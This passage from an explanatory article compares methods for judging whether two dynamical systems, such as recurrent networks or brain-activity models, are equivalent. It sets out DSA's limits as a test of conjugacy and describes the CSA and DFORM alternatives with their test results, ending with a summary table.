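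The 2026 study applies this to fixed recurrent networks inside reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. The inputs are the agent's current observation, its last action and its last reward. Researchers can record all of these in an artificial agent, but they can rarely record everything that reaches a brain area.

### Why rotation is the wrong test of conjugacy

In July 2026, Godara and colleagues argued that even perfectly fitted matrices wouldn't make DSA a test of conjugacy. Let h be a relabelling that makes two systems conjugate, so that h(f(x)) = g(h(x)). Let Φ(x) be a list of measurements for the first system and F the matrix that advances them by one step. Ψ(y) and G are the same for the second system. Finally, let P be the matrix that expresses the second system's measurements in terms of the first's, so that Ψ(h(x)) = PΦ(x). Then

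GPΦ(x) = GΨ(h(x)) = Ψ(g(h(x))) = Ψ(h(f(x))) = PΦ(f(x)) = PFΦ(x).

This means that GP = PF or, if P is invertible, G = PFP⁻¹. DSA searches all rotations and reflections, and only those, for a matrix to take the place of P. Godara and colleagues show that this search includes matrices that no relabelling could produce and leaves out some that a relabelling does produce.

Two systems can be conjugate even if P is not a rotation, because P is a rotation only if the relabelling preserves the weight that the measurements give to each region of states. For example, if the weight is length along an interval, a relabelling that stretches one part and squeezes another doesn't preserve it.

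This restriction matters less if we weight states by how often each system visits them. With this weighting, if the recorded states of the two systems correspond under h, the average product of any two measurements is the same in both systems, and P is a rotation for complete lists of measurements. The scaling in step 3 of DSA has roughly this effect.

A limited list can still make DSA fail. In the earlier example, one unit, x, halves at every step, and the conjugate unit is always its cube, x³. DSA fits a coefficient of 1/2 to the first and 1/8 to the second. Adding delays doesn't make the coefficients match, because every delayed copy of x is a multiple of x, so the list for x never includes x³. The ring may have been an easier case because the activity of over 100 neurons provides many different functions of position on the ring.

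A rotation is not sufficient for conjugacy either, because relabelling states must preserve products of measurements. If one measurement is the product of two others, it still is after relabelling, but a general rotation of the list can break this relation. Godara and colleagues give an example with two systems. The states of one are endless sequences of coin tosses, and the states of the other are endless sequences of rolls of a three-sided die. Each step shifts the sequence by one place. A transformation that acts like a rotation makes their Koopman operators identical. But the shift leaves two coin sequences unchanged (all heads and all tails), whereas it leaves three die sequences unchanged. A relabelling would preserve the number of unchanged sequences, so the systems are not conjugate.

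The same failure can occur with ordinary recordings. Each value of the chaotic logistic map x → 4x(1 − x) fully determines the next, but the map's long-run autocorrelation is zero at every delay. A linear fit to past values therefore predicts the map no better than it predicts independent random numbers with the same mean and variance. If we keep all the delayed directions, DSA's distance between the map and these random numbers approaches zero as the recordings get longer.

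### CSA searches over relabellings

Godara and colleagues propose conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), which allows only matrices that come from a relabelling of states. The researcher first chooses a family of candidate relabellings h_θ, where θ is one or more adjustable numbers. For each candidate, regression finds the matrix P_θ that best predicts Ψ(h_θ(x)) from Φ(x) over a set of sample states. The score is

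min over θ of ‖P_θF − GP_θ‖/‖P_θ‖.

P_θ doesn't have to be square, so the two lists can have different lengths. CSA returns both the score and the best θ, which gives an explicit match between the states of the two systems.

The main tests used logistic maps x → kx(1 − x) with ten values of k between 2 and 4, whose behavior ranges from a single stable point to chaos. The researchers computed distances between all pairs of maps, then repeated this after replacing each state x of one map in each pair with x + θ sin(πx). Since the changed maps were conjugate to the originals, the pattern of distances should have stayed the same. The correlation between the old and new distances stayed close to 1 up to θ = 0.30 for CSA, but fell below 0.5 for DSA. CSA also recovered θ.

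Another test kept the maps the same but used waves as the measurements for one side and polynomials for the other. The correlation with the original distances was 0.977 for CSA and 0.671 for DSA. This result is less relevant to DSA as people normally use it, with delays for both systems.

The last test did use delays. It compared simple systems that approach a fixed point with conjugate versions made by relabelling their states with a wavy function. The CSA distance never exceeded about 0.08, while the DSA distance (divided by the square root of the rank) rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8. Without this division, the DSA distance stayed about the same as the rank increased. This test provides the most important result against DSA because it shows that the problem can arise with DSA's own type of data.

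The tests are much weaker evidence that CSA would work in practice. In every test, Godara and colleagues gave CSA a family that contained the true relabelling, and in the last they also used the systems' known equations to calculate P_θ. Their stated aim was to isolate the mathematical problem, and they leave the choice of family for future work. Nobody knows the right family for two brains. If the chosen family is too narrow, CSA will give a large distance for conjugate systems, just as DSA can.

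### DFORM aligns the vector fields themselves

DFORM (Diffeomorphic vector field alignment FOR learned Models), from Chen and colleagues, learns the relabelling with a neural network and needs no list of measurements. A diffeomorphism is a smooth relabelling whose inverse is also smooth.

Let f(x) and g(y) be the rates of change of two models, and let φ be a relabelling from x to y. When x moves a small distance, φ(x) moves by the Jacobian matrix J of φ times that distance, so the relabelling turns f(x) into Jf(x). If Jf(x) points in the same direction as g(φ(x)) for every x, the two models follow the same paths after relabelling, and Chen and colleagues call them smoothly orbitally equivalent.

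To learn φ, DFORM draws sample states and makes both arrows at each one the same length. If v and w are the resulting arrows in n dimensions, the loss is

‖v − w‖²/n = 2(1 − cos angle)/n.

DFORM averages this over samples from both systems, using the inverse of φ for one direction. It first learns a linear map with a constant shift, then adds a smooth nonlinear deformation. To get the final score, called orbital similarity, it averages the cosine of the angle between matching arrows in each direction and takes the lower average, which is 1 for a perfect match.

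By default, the score ignores speed. Systems with rates of change −x and −3x get a perfect score because all their arrows point towards the origin. Chen and colleagues also provide a version that accounts for speed, which would be better for comparing how long memories last.

In one test, the researchers used DFORM to compare pairs of linear systems. When a linear map related the two, the average cosine in one direction was above 0.95, even with 128 dimensions. But DFORM usually learned a different relabelling from the one the researchers had used. If A is invertible and H turns the rule A into HAH⁻¹, then HA does too, because (HA)A(HA)⁻¹ = HAH⁻¹. A perfect score therefore doesn't identify a unique match between states.

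This affects nonlinear networks too. In some training runs, DFORM matched the dynamics near the origin almost perfectly but put the other fixed points in the wrong places. Choosing the best of five runs usually solved this. Chen and colleagues argue that methods based on linear approximations, including DSA, cannot detect such an error because they don't return a relabelling of states.

DFORM doesn't always give equivalent systems a score of 1. Two Van der Pol oscillators, which settle into repeating cycles of different shapes, had an average cosine of 0.904 with a linear map and 0.971 with a nonlinear one. High scores don't prove equivalence either. A line attractor scored as quite similar to systems with one stable point and to systems with two, although it is equivalent to neither. The researchers consider this useful because systems with slightly different attractors can behave almost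 identically for a long time.

DFORM can also compare a large model with a small template. In an 18-dimensional system, it found a saddle-like repeating cycle that didn't show up in simulated trajectories. Chen and colleagues then applied the method to 30 models of 100 units each, fitted to brain scans of people at rest. Models with a stable cycle generally scored above about 0.8 against a template for such a cycle, but some models without one also scored high.

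DFORM avoids dependence between samples because researchers choose the states and can draw them independently. They still have to choose which region to draw from, since a match in one region may not hold in another. Chen and colleagues recommend states that the model visits in normal operation.

But DFORM needs the rate of change at every state it samples, which generally requires the model's equations. It could in principle use rates estimated from recordings, and Chen and colleagues cite promising early work by others on this. How to handle inputs that vary continuously over time remains an open problem.

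### What each result supports

| Method | What it needs | If two systems appear similar | If they appear different |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Recordings at regular intervals | Similar linear rules predict their activity from its past | Their rules may differ, but so may their inputs, or the settings or search may be at fault |
| InputDSA | Recordings of activity and input | They respond to input in a similar, approximately linear way | Their own dynamics or their use of input may differ, and the two parts of the distance help to show which |
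| CSA | Fitted matrices, lists of measurements and a family of relabellings | One candidate relabelling approximately matches their rules, as far as the measurements describe them | No candidate matches, but a relabelling outside the family might |
| DFORM | The equations of both models | A smooth relabelling matches their directions of movement at the sampled states | Training found no good match, but one may exist |

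For artificial networks, researchers can use DFORM and check the result against fixed points. For a brain, they usually have only recordings. DSA is then the easiest of the four methods to apply, and causal optimal transport is an alternative if there are enough repeated runs. Researchers can also fit a model to each recording and compare the models with DFORM. The result then depends on how well the models fit, and two models that predict the recorded activity equally well may behave differently in states the brain never visited.
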